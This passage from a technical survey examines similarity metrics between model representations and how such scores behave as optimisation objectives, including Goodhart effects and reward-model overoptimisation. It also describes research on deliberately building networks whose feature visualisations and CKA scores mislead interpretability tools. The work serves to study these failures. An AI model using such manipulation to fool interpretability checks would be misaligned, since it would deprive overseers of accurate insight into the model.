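Shi and colleagues question whether the spanning tree tests global structure. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. A link can be the nearest-neighbour link of at most two inputs, so these links make up at least half of the tree. In the image and language models they studied, about 88% of the links that two trees shared were nearest-neighbour links. The spanning-tree score therefore mostly measures whether models agree on each input's nearest neighbour, which also explains why it correlates so highly with mKNN. The trees shared more of the other links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues did not establish a trend with model size in these links.

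They also argue that Gröger and colleagues' calibration can remove a real trend in CKA, because the observed maximum and the shuffled maximum may come from different layers. Suppose the best-matching layer scores 0.40, with a chance level of 0.10. If the models have no other layers, the calibrated score is about 0.33. Now suppose a larger model also has a layer that scores 0.38, with a chance level of 0.35. The observed maximum is still 0.40, but the shuffled maximum rises to about 0.35, so the calibrated score falls to 0.08. The calibration still protects against false positives, but the calibrated score is no longer a fair measure of how similar the best layers are.

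For the LLaMA-1 models, calibrating the maximum changed the trend in CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, a drop that Shi and colleagues could predict from the features of single models. When they chose the layers in advance, either in the middle of the network or at the end, the calibrated trend with language-model size kept its sign. In Gröger and colleagues' results, unbiased CKA already corrects for most of the effect of width, so the further drop from 0.65 to −0.01 probably has more to do with the search over layers than with width. Whether models converge globally therefore remains open.

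Researchers also dispute how local the shared neighbourhoods are. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs are the nearest 1%, but ten out of a million are the nearest 0.001%. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that mKNN between image and language models fell by up to a factor of 50 on larger sets of inputs when $k$ stayed at 1. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to the finer scale. But mKNN between models of the same modality fell by at most a factor of 2 over the same range, so a finer scale doesn't make agreement impossible. The most likely explanation is that image and language models agree on broad categories but not on much detail within them. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) compared the two directly and found that the models agreed much more on how cluster centres are arranged than on how inputs are arranged within a cluster.

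When comparing mKNN across datasets of different sizes, it is best to hold the ratio of $k$ to $n$ fixed. This keeps the chance baseline almost the same and compares the models at a similar level of detail.

#### How order can be shared without distances

The findings that models share neighbourhoods without sharing distances are in some tension with the theory of ordinal embedding. *Local Ordinal Embedding* (2014) proves that comparisons between nearby points determine a whole arrangement as the number of points grows without limit. Two models with few dimensions that agreed perfectly on local order would therefore also have to agree on distances, given unlimited inputs. The findings don't contradict the theorem, because the models agree only partially and have many dimensions.

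Shi and colleagues offer one explanation for how training could lead models to share the order of their distances but not the values. In their simplified model of contrastive learning, where a network learns to place related items close together, two learners with different training objectives can learn the same underlying relation through different increasing functions. With enough data, their distances have the same order but different values, much like two metrics with different link functions. Preregistered tests confirmed the main predictions in the simplified model. Several predictions of the wider theory failed in trained networks that didn't meet the model's assumptions, so it isn't clear how much of the difference between real models this mechanism explains.

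## Using a similarity score as an objective

So far, the similarity scores have described existing features. A score can also be the objective of an optimisation loop, which repeatedly changes or selects candidates to raise it. The candidates might be written explanations of a latent, directions in activation space, or the weights of a whole network.

Applying an increasing function to a single score never changes which candidate scores highest. It can change whether a search finds that candidate, and how quickly, because some search methods use the scores' values and not only their order.

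### What each search method uses

Best-of-n selection generates $n$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. A tournament compares candidates in pairs or small groups and keeps the winners. Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores doesn't change which candidates either method keeps. If you score every candidate against the same target feature, the metric only needs to rank candidates correctly by their similarity to that target (anchored order).

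CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) also uses only the order of the scores. It draws a batch of candidates from a normal distribution, sorts them by score, and moves the centre of the distribution to a weighted average of the best ones. The weights depend on rank, so the top candidate gets the same weight whether it leads by 0.3 or by 0.001. The scores also affect the distribution's spread and shape only through their ranking.

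Gradient ascent changes a candidate $x$ in small steps, each in the direction in which the score rises fastest. If we replace the score $s$ with $g(s)$, the gradient becomes

$$\nabla g(s(x))=g'(s(x))\,\nabla s(x)$$

When $g'$ is positive, the direction stays the same and only the length of the step changes. For $g(s)=s^8$, the multiplier is 3.8 at a score of 0.9, 0.06 at 0.5 and 0.0001 at 0.2, so a search that starts at 0.2 would hardly move. Dividing each gradient by its length fixes this, except where the function is flat. Isotonic regression produces flat stretches because its fitted curve is a staircase, so a score recalibrated that way may have trustworthy values and still be useless for gradient ascent.

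Policy-gradient training is a common way to train language models on a reward. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Many versions first subtract the average reward for that prompt and divide by the standard deviation. This cancels any shift or positive scaling of the reward, so interval validity is enough, and the linear relation between the score and what it measures can differ from prompt to prompt.

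When training compares each reward with the average, a nonlinear rescaling of the rewards can change which answers it encourages, even if their ranking stays the same. Suppose three answers get rewards of 0.04, 0.36 and 0.81. The average is 0.40, so training discourages the middle answer. Taking square roots changes the rewards to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, with an average of 0.57, so training now encourages the middle answer.

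Bayesian optimisation suits scores that take a lot of computation. It fits a model that predicts the scores of untested candidates and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. A common rule is to test the candidate with the largest expected improvement over the best score so far. Suppose that best score is 0.5, candidate X will certainly score 0.6, and candidate Y has a 20% chance of scoring 0.95 and otherwise falls short of 0.5. The expected improvements are 0.10 for X and 0.09 for Y, so X is tested first. If the scores are squared, which keeps their order, the expected improvements become 0.11 for X and 0.13 for Y, so Y is tested first. Some variants model only the outcomes of comparisons, but the usual ones model values.

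### Where order stops being enough

Even best-of-n requires more than a correct ordering if the objective combines several scores. Suppose candidate A scores 0.9 and 0.2 on two features, and candidate B scores 0.5 on both. A has the higher mean, 0.55 to 0.50. Taking the square root of each score keeps all four in the same order, but B then has the higher mean, 0.707 to 0.698.

Ranking candidates by their worst score avoids this problem. B wins before and after any increasing transformation, as long as the same one applies to both features. But the worst score is a different objective from the average and may not be the one you want.

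Subtracting a penalty from the score causes the same problem. Suppose A has a score of 0.8 and a penalty of 0.3, while B has a score of 0.6 and no penalty. With a weight of 0.5 on the penalty, A wins by 0.65 to 0.60. If we take square roots of the scores first, B wins by 0.775 to 0.744. A fixed weight only makes sense if a difference of 0.1 in score is equally valuable everywhere on the scale. If all the scores are halved, halving the weight gives the same decisions, but no single weight can preserve every decision after a nonlinear transformation. Alternatively, you can set a maximum penalty and take the highest score among the candidates that meet it, which uses only the order of the scores.

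Stopping rules also differ in the kind of validity they require. Stopping after ten rounds without a new best score requires only ordinal validity. Stopping when a round gains less than 0.01 requires interval validity, since a rise from 0.900 to 0.906 would end the search, but the same rise after squaring the scores (0.810 to 0.821) would not. Stopping the search or accepting a candidate at a fixed score, such as 0.8, requires knowing what reference similarity that score corresponds to.

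### An agent that revises explanations

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent called DAFI that explains SAE latents by writing hypotheses, testing them and revising the ones that fail. Its scores rate explanations rather than pairs of features, but the loop uses them in the same way. Each explanation has three parts:

| Part | How the agent scores it | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
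| What activates the latent | Share of matching prompts that activate it, and share of near misses that don't | 0.8 for both |
| Which output tokens the latent promotes | Share of the promotion that the hypothesis covers, minus a penalty for covering suppressed tokens | 0.5 |
| How the two are connected | Rating by a language model, from 1 to 5 | 4 |

After each round, the agent revises a part that failed and reruns only the steps that the revision affects. It stops when all three parts pass or after ten rounds, and it can give up earlier if the scores stop improving. It then returns the best round, ranking rounds first by whether all three parts passed and then by the individual scores.

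The cutoffs are the step that depends on the scores' actual values, not just their ranking. They determine what to revise, when to stop and which rounds rank first. Across 250 latents from Gemma-2-2B, the share of explanations that met every cutoff rose from 8.0% to 80.0%. The agent entered an average of 2.92 rounds per latent, and only eight latents reached the ten-round limit.

Because the loop stops as soon as everything passes, many explanations end up just above the cutoffs. Only 62.8% would pass if the output cutoff were 0.6 instead of 0.5, and only 16.4% if the connection cutoff were 5 instead of 4. These figures seem to come from recounting the finished explanations, so an agent that aimed for the stricter cutoffs from the start might do better. The 80% pass rate therefore depends largely on the cutoffs. The claim that revision helps is much better supported, since the pass rate rose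 by 6.4 to 72.0 percentage points under all 27 combinations of cutoffs that Liu and colleagues tried.

The output score also subtracts a penalty for covering suppressed tokens, and the weight of that penalty can change which hypothesis scores higher. Suppose a broad hypothesis covers 90% of the promotion but also suppressed tokens equal to 30% of the same total, while a narrow one covers 65% and no suppressed tokens. The narrow hypothesis scores higher, 0.65 to 0.60. If the penalty counted half as much, the broad one would score higher, 0.75 to 0.65. The two terms have the same unit because they are shares of the same total, but weighting them equally is still a choice.

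To check the agent's ratings of the connection, two authors independently rated 40 explanations without seeing its scores. Their ratings had Spearman correlations of 0.809 and 0.777 with the agent's, and 0.865 with each other. For this loop, agreement at the cutoff matters more than correlation. The agent's pass decisions matched one author's in 38 of 40 cases and the other's in 37, which is good evidence that the agent applies the cutoff much as a person would.

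This evidence is also limited. The sample was chosen to include low, middle and high ratings, which makes agreement easier than among explanations near the cutoff. The comparison with people also covers only one of the three scores. When Liu and colleagues had a second language model judge all the eligible explanations, it agreed with 80.4% of the pass-or-fail decisions on the connection. If each model passed 80% of the explanations, they would agree on 68% by chance.

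The cutoffs also affect later runs, because the agent stores successful revisions as reusable advice. After it worked through 120 latents, its pass rate on 50 held-out latents rose from 58.0% to 92.0%.

### Penalties on similar decoder directions

In SAE training, the similarity score is an objective to minimise. Similar decoder directions within one SAE can be a symptom of absorption. For example, a latent for words that start with E may not activate on "elephant" because the latent for elephants already includes that information. Similar directions can also result from composition, where the SAE learns one latent for "red square" instead of separate latents for "red" and "square".

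Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, add a penalty to the usual training loss. For an SAE with $m$ latents, it is essentially

$$0.25\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\max_{j\neq i}\cos(d_i,d_j)\Big)^2$$

To save computation, they look for each latent's maximum within a random group of 8,192 latents, redrawn at each training step.

This objective depends on the size of the cosines, not just their order, in two places. The weight of 0.25 sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and lower cosines. The square, meant to penalise highly similar latents more, affects how much each latent contributes to the penalty. For example, two latents with highest cosines of 0.8 and 0 have a lower average than two at 0.5 each (0.4 against 0.5), but a higher average once the cosines are squared (0.32 against 0.25).

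Some theory supports using the squared cosine. In a model of absorption from Suvorikova and colleagues, a general and a specific feature have perpendicular directions, and the general one is $c$ times as strong as the specific one whenever both are present. The latent that absorbs the general feature then has the direction $d_{\text{specific}}+c\,d_{\text{general}}$, before scaling to length 1. Its cosine with the general latent is $c/\sqrt{1+c^2}$. The squared cosine, $c^2/(1+c^2)$, is the share of the absorbing latent's energy that comes from the general feature. With $c=0.5$, the cosine is 0.45 and the share is 20%. In this idealised case, the squared cosine measures how strong the absorbed feature is rather than how often absorption happens.

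Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, arrive at the square from steering. Suppose you raise latent $j$ by $\delta$ and read off every latent's value by taking the dot product with its decoder direction. The value of latent $k$ changes by $\delta\cos(d_j,d_k)$, so the total squared disturbance to the other latents is

$$\delta^2\sum_{k\neq j}\cos^2(d_j,d_k)$$

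They prove that, in a linear model of this kind, squared cosines give an upper bound on the average mismatch between the intended and actual effects of an intervention on the output, so an SAE with a lower sum of squared cosines doesn't necessarily have less mismatch. Their penalty is this sum over all pairs, which also pushes opposite directions toward orthogonality. The OrtSAE penalty uses signed cosines and mostly ignores opposite directions.

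The weights in the two papers can't be compared directly. The largest weight Miller and colleagues tried, 0.0001, is far smaller than 0.25, but it multiplies a sum over all 523,776 pairs of 1,024 randomly drawn latents, so it is equivalent to a weight of about 52 on the average squared cosine. Accuracy on a set of school maths problems did not differ significantly between the weights Miller and colleagues tried.

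The cosine's value as a target also depends on whether lower cosines go with less absorption and composition. The results here are for SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B with about 70 active latents. The composition rate measures how well a second SAE can rebuild the decoder directions from a few shared parts.

| SAE | Mean highest cosine | Composition | Absorption | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
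| ReLU | 0.549 | 0.527 | 0.371 | 0.784 |
| BatchTopK | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 | 0.843 |
| Matryoshka | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 | 0.811 |
| OrtSAE | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 | 0.836 |

Adding the penalty to BatchTopK, which gives OrtSAE, cuts absorption by more than half with a small loss in reconstruction. However, the Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested groups of latents from general to specific, has a higher mean cosine than OrtSAE and far less absorption. So mean cosine doesn't correctly rank even these four designs by absorption.

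The abstract's claim that OrtSAE finds "9% more distinct features" depends on a fixed cutoff. Korznikov and colleagues call a latent unique if its cosine with every latent in the other SAE is below 0.2. By this definition, 9% of OrtSAE's latents are unique compared with BatchTopK, and 1.5% of BatchTopK's are unique compared with OrtSAE. The closest of 65,536 random directions in this model would have a cosine of about 0.09 with a given latent, so a unique latent has almost no counterpart. Many latents that would be unmatched at the seed studies' cutoff of 0.7 don't count as unique here.

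A common objection to penalising cosines is that it pushes apart features that really are similar. *MetaSAEs* (2026) instead penalises latents whose directions a second SAE can rebuild from a few parts. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises overlap between one latent's encoder direction and another's decoder direction. That penalty can be zero for two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.8 if the encoder fully separates them, so it targets interference between latents more than similarity.

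Cosines can also guide the choice of training settings without entering the loss. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs with different numbers of active latents on toy data and found that the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions was lowest at the true number. Choosing the minimum requires only the order of the averages, but the averages themselves depend on the size of each cosine. If the curve is shallow, averaging squared cosines instead could move the minimum.

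### Interpretability measures as training targets

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) measured how well people could interpret 767 units (neurons or channels) from nine vision networks. Participants saw images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new images activates it strongly. The unit's score is the share of correct answers. None of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, so the researchers argue for optimising networks directly for interpretability, using an automated measure in place of people.

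Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, provide such a measure, the Machine Interpretability Score. A model of image similarity replaces the participants. If $m_i$ is the margin by which it favours the correct answer in task $i$, the score is

$$\text{MIS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(\alpha m_i)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and $N$ is 20. They set $\alpha$, the only free parameter, so that the scores cover roughly the same range as the human ones.

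This calibration can also change the order of units, because the curve is applied to each task before averaging. Suppose unit A has margins of 4 and 0 in two tasks, and unit B has 1.5 in both. With $\alpha=1$, B scores higher, at 0.82 to A's 0.74. With $\alpha=0.25$, A scores higher, at 0.62 to B's 0.59. In gradient-based training, the curve would also determine which tasks have the most influence. It is 25 times steeper at a predicted probability of 0.5 than at 0.99 or 0.01, so training would do little to improve the tasks that the similarity model gets most wrong.

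The evidence for the measure is strong on existing networks. For units that people had already rated, its Pearson and Spearman correlations with the human scores were both 0.80, close to the estimated noise ceiling of 0.82. The researchers then used the measure to pick the easiest and hardest units in two networks and tested them on 236 new participants. The human scores followed the predicted order and were close to the predicted values, which supports the measure's values as well as its ranking.

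However, the human scores may not be comparable between networks. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task with uninformative images in place of the strongly activating ones. Guessing would give 50%, but participants got 60.0% right for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, probably by working out what the unit does not respond to. The original scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting the baselines leaves about 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26 for ViT-B/32, and Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses.

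But if we also divide by the gap between the baseline and the maximum score, as the permutation calibration for whole models does, ResNet-50 gets 57.5% and ViT-B/32 gets 56.9%, so the two networks are practically tied. A loop that used this score to choose between architectures would need the same zero and unit of measurement for both, but a loop that compared units within one network might not.

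The interpretability index in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) is the average similarity between the five images that most activate a direction. It resembles the clarity score of SemanticLens. Directions found by clustering had a mean index of −0.0159, compared with −0.0188 for the best sparse autoencoder. The units are arbitrary, so the gap of 0.0029 can't measure how much more interpretable the clustering directions are, and even comparing the means assumes interval validity.

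*This Looks Better than That* (2024) optimised training settings, rather than weights directly, for networks that classify images by comparing them with learned prototypes. A Bayesian search maximised an objective that combined accuracy with prototype quality, so the numerical values of both affected the search and the trade-off between them. In one comparison, this search produced a network with 86.2% accuracy and a prototype score of 81.4, while a search that considered only accuracy produced one with 86.4% and 67.6. In a weighted sum, the first network scores higher as long as a point of prototype score is worth at least 0.015 points of accuracy, so the choice between the two hardly depends on how the measures are weighted.

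| Method or rule | Validity it needs |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n, tournaments or CMA-ES on one score | Ordinal (anchored order if all candidates share a target) |
| Gradient ascent on one score | Ordinal for the direction, but step sizes depend on the link function, which must not be flat |
| Policy gradient with normalised rewards | Interval, within each group of answers |
| Bayesian optimisation with expected improvement | Interval |
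| Any method that maximises an average of scores | Interval |
| Any method that maximises the worst of several scores | Ordinal, with global order |
| Score minus a weighted penalty | Interval, with a weight chosen for the score's unit |
| Stop after a set number of rounds without a new best | Ordinal |
| Stop when the gain falls below a set amount | Interval, with a known unit |
| Stop or accept at a fixed cutoff | Correct order around the cutoff, and the reference similarity it stands for |

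## How a good ranking fails under optimisation

A score can do very well in a ranking test and still be a poor objective. The rank correlation describes only the candidates you sampled, and an optimisation loop moves towards whatever scores highest, which may be a kind of candidate that is rare in the sample or missing from it.

### Five bad candidates in a thousand

Suppose a metric scores the five worst of 1,000 candidates above all the others but keeps the remaining 995 in the correct order. Each of the 995 drops five places, and each of the five rises 995 places, so Spearman's correlation is

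$$\rho=1-\frac{6\,(995\times5^2+5\times995^2)}{1000\,(1000^2-1)}=0.970$$

The metric also ranks 99.0% of pairs of candidates correctly. But the candidate it scores highest out of all 1,000 is certain to be one of the five worst. You could easily miss this in a test, because a random sample of 200 candidates contains none of those five about a third of the time, and the measured correlation is then perfect.

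The damage depends on how many candidates you search. Suppose you draw $n$ candidates independently from this population and keep the one with the highest score.

| Candidates drawn | Chance of picking one of the five worst | Average percentile of the pick (100 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 50 |
| 14 | 7% | 87 |
| 100 | 39% | 60 |
| 500 | 92% | 8 |

Fourteen candidates give the best result. With about 140 or more, you would do better to pick at random.

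Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use a general formula for this calculation. Let $Q(u)$ be the average reference value of candidates at score percentile $u$, written as a fraction. The expected reference value of the best of $n$ is

$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

The weight $n\,u^{n-1}$ moves towards the top of the ranking as $n$ grows. At $n=64$, 47% of it lies above the 99th percentile. Errors confined to the top fraction $\delta$ of scores can change the result by at most $1-(1-\delta)^n$ times the range of the reference. With $\delta=0.005$, this bound is 5% of the range for 10 candidates and 39% for 100.

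### The best of a hundred

A much weaker correlation can be enough to select a good candidate if the errors are well behaved. Suppose the score and the reference are jointly normal with a Pearson correlation of 0.6, which corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.58. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean score, so its expected reference value is $0.6\times2.5=1.5$ standard deviations above the mean.

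Selection still helps a lot, since the winner is below average on the reference only about 4% of the time. But the score overstates the gain, because a score this high is usually partly luck. Multiplying standardised scores by 0.6 corrects the overstatement without changing the winner. Searching more candidates also keeps helping, although slowly. The top scorer among 10,000 candidates should be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean on the reference.

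Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) call this effect regressional Goodhart in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the score is the reference plus independent normal noise, the expected share of a high score's lead over the mean that is real equals the variance of the reference divided by the variance of the score. This ratio is also the slope from the calibration tests. With a correlation of 0.6, the share is 36%. The winner scores about 4.2 of the reference's standard deviations above the mean, of which about 1.5 are expected to be real.

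This reassuring picture depends on the tails of the error distribution. Suppose half of the candidates have a reference value of 1 and half have 0, and the score adds an independent error. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, a score of 4 is 33 times as likely to come from a candidate with value 1, and the ratio keeps growing at higher scores. With Laplace errors of scale 1, whose tails fall off exponentially, the ratio stays at 2.7, so at most 73% of winners have value 1 however many candidates you try. With even heavier tails, such as those of Student's $t$, the ratio falls back towards 1. The highest scores are almost entirely error, so a large enough search is little better than a random pick.

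Gui and colleagues prove this three-way split for bounded reference values. The proof also covers bounded scores such as cosines if some increasing function of the score has this form, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. They show that even with normal errors, best-of-n can do worse than random selection if the worst candidates have the largest errors. In one such simulation, more search made the selected candidates worse even though the score's rank accuracy was 0.828. Something similar could happen with activation scores, which are noisier for rare latents because they are computed from fewer tokens. If rare latents are also worse matches, a search over many candidates will tend to select them.

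Real data may not be normally distributed either. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) plots the reference rewards of 8,192 answers to each of four prompts and finds that the rewards depart systematically from a normal distribution, particularly in the tails.

### Noise optimised to resemble brain recordings

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, tested what a high similarity score guarantees. They started with random numbers in the same shape as a neural dataset and used gradient ascent to change them until their similarity to the dataset was close to 1. They did this for five sets of electrode recordings from monkeys and several measures, including CKA, linear regression and angular Procrustes (the Procrustes comparison expressed as an angle and rescaled so that 1 is a perfect match).

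As the score rose, they checked whether a simple classifier could read the task from the synthetic data. In two of the datasets, Mante 2013 and Siegel 2015, monkeys watched coloured moving dots and had to respond to either the colour or the motion. The classifier had to tell which of the two mattered on a given trial. On the Siegel data, even when CKA was near its maximum, the classifier was less accurate on the synthetic data than on the real recordings. The same was true when the score was linear regression without regularisation or cross-validation.

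The optimisation always captured the data's largest principal component first. Principal components are perpendicular directions that account for successively less of the variance. When optimising angular Procrustes, smaller components were captured at moderate scores, but with CKA they were captured only when the score was already very high. A CKA score can therefore be nearly perfect even when a small component containing the task information is missing.

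Cloos and colleagues derived why. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of component $i$, and replace component $k$ with noise of the same variance. The similarity between the original and the altered data is then approximately

$$\text{CKA}\approx\frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\qquad\text{NBS}\approx\frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

where NBS (normalised Bures similarity) is the cosine of the Procrustes angle. Suppose there are two components, with 90% and 10% of the variance, and noise replaces the second.

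| Measure | Similarity after losing the second component |
|---|---|
| CKA | 0.99 |
| Angular CKA | 0.90 |
| NBS | 0.90 |
| Angular Procrustes | 0.71 |

Angular CKA is an increasing function of CKA, so the two rank all candidates identically, and the drop from 0.99 to 0.90 is only a change of scale. NBS and angular Procrustes also rank candidates identically and differ only in scale. The two pairs differ from each other in more than scale, because CKA squares the variances and is therefore hardly affected by small components. No rescaling of CKA can change how it ranks the candidates.

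No single cutoff marked a good score across datasets and measures. Cloos and colleagues looked for the score at which the synthetic data contained 90% of the task information in the recordings. For angular Procrustes, this score was about 0.5 on the Mante data and 0.8 on the Siegel data, so a cutoff from one dataset can be badly wrong on another even with the same measure. On the Mante data alone, the score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures.

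When random data with the same component variances replaced the recordings, the components appeared at almost the same scores. So the order in which components appear seems to depend on the similarity measure and how variance is spread across the components, and hardly on anything specific to brains.

These results describe datasets that one optimiser produced from noise. A network trained on the task becomes similar to the brain in a different way, and might contain the task information at a much lower score. Cloos and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the measure's behaviour from the optimiser's. The experiment still shows that a dataset can reach a near-maximal CKA without containing the information that most researchers would care about.

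An ordinary ranking test might not have revealed the difference between CKA and Procrustes. In Ding and colleagues' question-answering test, the two had almost the same rank correlation with function, and were also close on the vision tasks.

### Earlier warnings from CKA and feature visualisation

Two years earlier, in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) had optimised a network's weights instead of a synthetic dataset. They retrained an image classifier to keep its outputs close to the original ones while bringing the CKA between its layers to values they chose. They could make CKA high between the first and last layers, or between all layers, with only a slight loss of accuracy. They could also make the grid of CKA values resemble comical pictures.

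They found that the network had done this by shifting a group of images from a single class far away from the rest in one direction. This creates a new direction of very high variance, which dominates CKA. The next layer can ignore the shift if its weights are perpendicular to that direction. They also proved that moving a single input far enough can push CKA close to zero, although the distance needed in a real network was large.

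Davari and colleagues advised caution with CKA, especially for models whose training you don't control, and recommended using several measures instead of one. They did not conclude that CKA is useless, since ordinary training may not produce such shifts. Klabunde and colleagues include their result in a survey, along with a study in which researchers deleted neurons and found that CKA and Procrustes tracked the changes in function better than older correlation measures. The two findings are compatible because nobody had selected the damaged networks for their CKA.

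Later work has addressed parts of the problem. The triplet and quadruplet indices of Soares and colleagues limit the influence of outliers. Other researchers compare function more directly by stitching, which feeds the output of one network's early layers into the later layers of another. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that a variant of CKA computed on specially generated inputs could differ significantly from functional similarity measured by stitching.

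Feature visualisation is another case where optimisation finds inputs that ordinary data lack. It searches for an image that activates a unit as strongly as possible, which researchers then treat as a picture of what the unit detects. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which these pictures were misleading. In one, they added a small circuit that distinguishes natural images from visualisations. The circuit passes on the unit's normal response to natural images but substitutes an unrelated response to visualisations. Applying it to the whole last layer lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

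Their other method relies on visualisations activating units much more strongly than natural images do. They added units that are inactive over the normal range of activations and dominate above it. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualisations, while the network's accuracy did not change.

They also tested an unmanipulated network, Inception-V1. For each class, they compared the activations that visualisations and natural images produce in every layer. Through the first two thirds of the layers, a visualisation was about as similar to natural images of its own class as to images of other classes. The similarity rose only in the last third. The visualisations could still show real features of the later layers, so this is weaker evidence against them than the manipulated networks might suggest. But they don't explain most of the path from a natural image to the output.

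Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always together with examples from the dataset. SemanticLens relies on such examples, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that others have shown how to manipulate these examples too.

### Evidence from reward models

The most detailed measurements of this problem come from language-model training. Developers train a reward model on people's preferences to score a language model's answers, then optimise the answers for that score. The reward model corresponds to the similarity metric, and the preferences it should predict correspond to the reference.

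People's judgements are too expensive to collect at every step, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in their place. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimised answers against them. The gold reward first rose, then fell, while the smaller models' own rewards kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the answers have moved from the original distribution. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, and the gold reward followed

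$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The peak is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and the gain disappears at twice that distance. Because $d$ grows so slowly with $n$, this can take a very long search. If the peak is at $n=100$, the formula gives zero gain only at about 5 million candidates. The formula was fitted to searches of up to 1,000 answers and then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

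Regressional Goodhart alone would never make the gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, for which its scores no longer follow the gold reward. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

Later evidence suggests that the fall is not universal. Gui and colleagues examined 13 public reward models on five tasks, with up to 32 answers per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation. With one of those six models, Eurus-RM-7B, correctness peaked at two answers and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at 32. With three others, selection made results worse from the second answer onwards. These searches were short, so they can't rule out a later fall in the other 59 combinations.

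#### Why a perfect ranking can be a slow teacher

A good ranking can also fail without over-optimisation. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that policy-gradient training is slow if the rewards of the language model's likely answers are too close together, even if their order is perfect. They trained a language model with several reward models, all normalised to a common scale. One ranked answers in the same order as the reference (again a larger reward model) but compressed the differences between their rewards.

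| Reward model | Variance of rewards | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on answers from a public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the model's own answers | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Trained only on the public dataset | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Perfect but compressed | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The reward model with a perfect ranking raised the reference reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models. After one pass through the data, the gain in reference reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.834 with the variance of the rewards and −0.283 with accuracy on the model's own answers. There were only six reward models, and the deliberately compressed one accounts for much of the negative correlation, so accuracy is not generally a disadvantage. With longer training, the less accurate models stopped raising the reference reward sooner, and some began to lower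 it.

Metric A in the five-pair example has the same weakness because its scores are bunched near the top of the scale. This doesn't matter for best-of-n, where Razin and colleagues show that a perfect ranking is always optimal. Training methods that divide by the standard deviation of the rewards would cancel a uniform compression, but not one that compresses only part of the scale.

The first two rows of the table also show why the test sample matters. The second reward model looks clearly better than the first on the public dataset, but it is worse on the answers that the optimisation has to rank.

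#### Where the comparison may break down

Over-optimisation could be milder for similarity scores than for reward models. A cosine between decoder directions has no training data for a search to stray from, and you can often work out in advance what it ignores. A signed cosine also reaches its maximum of 1 only when two directions are identical. If the reference depends only on direction, a search for a given direction can't go wrong at that maximum, whereas no reward model score guarantees a good answer.

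This protection is weaker for scores that compare summaries. Two features can have the same written description, and so a perfect score, without having the same effects. Most searches also stop below the maximum score. In the experiments with brain data, a lot could still be missing at that point.

The type of search also matters. When you look up a latent's nearest neighbour in another SAE, you choose from a fixed list of latents that nobody trained to score well against yours. The only danger then comes from the number of candidates, $n$, which is very large at 131,000. An agent that rewrites explanations until they pass is much closer to the reward-model case, because each revision responds to the score.

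### Safeguards and their limits

To retest a ranking on optimised candidates, researchers can save candidates from the start, middle and end of a search, say 30 from each, and compute their reference values. If the average reference value stops rising while the average score continues to rise, the search has gone too far. The rank correlation within each group is also useful, but it will usually fall towards the end even if nothing is wrong, because the candidates become more alike.

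The retest covers only the search you ran. A stronger optimiser, or the same one with more steps, may reach candidates that behave differently.

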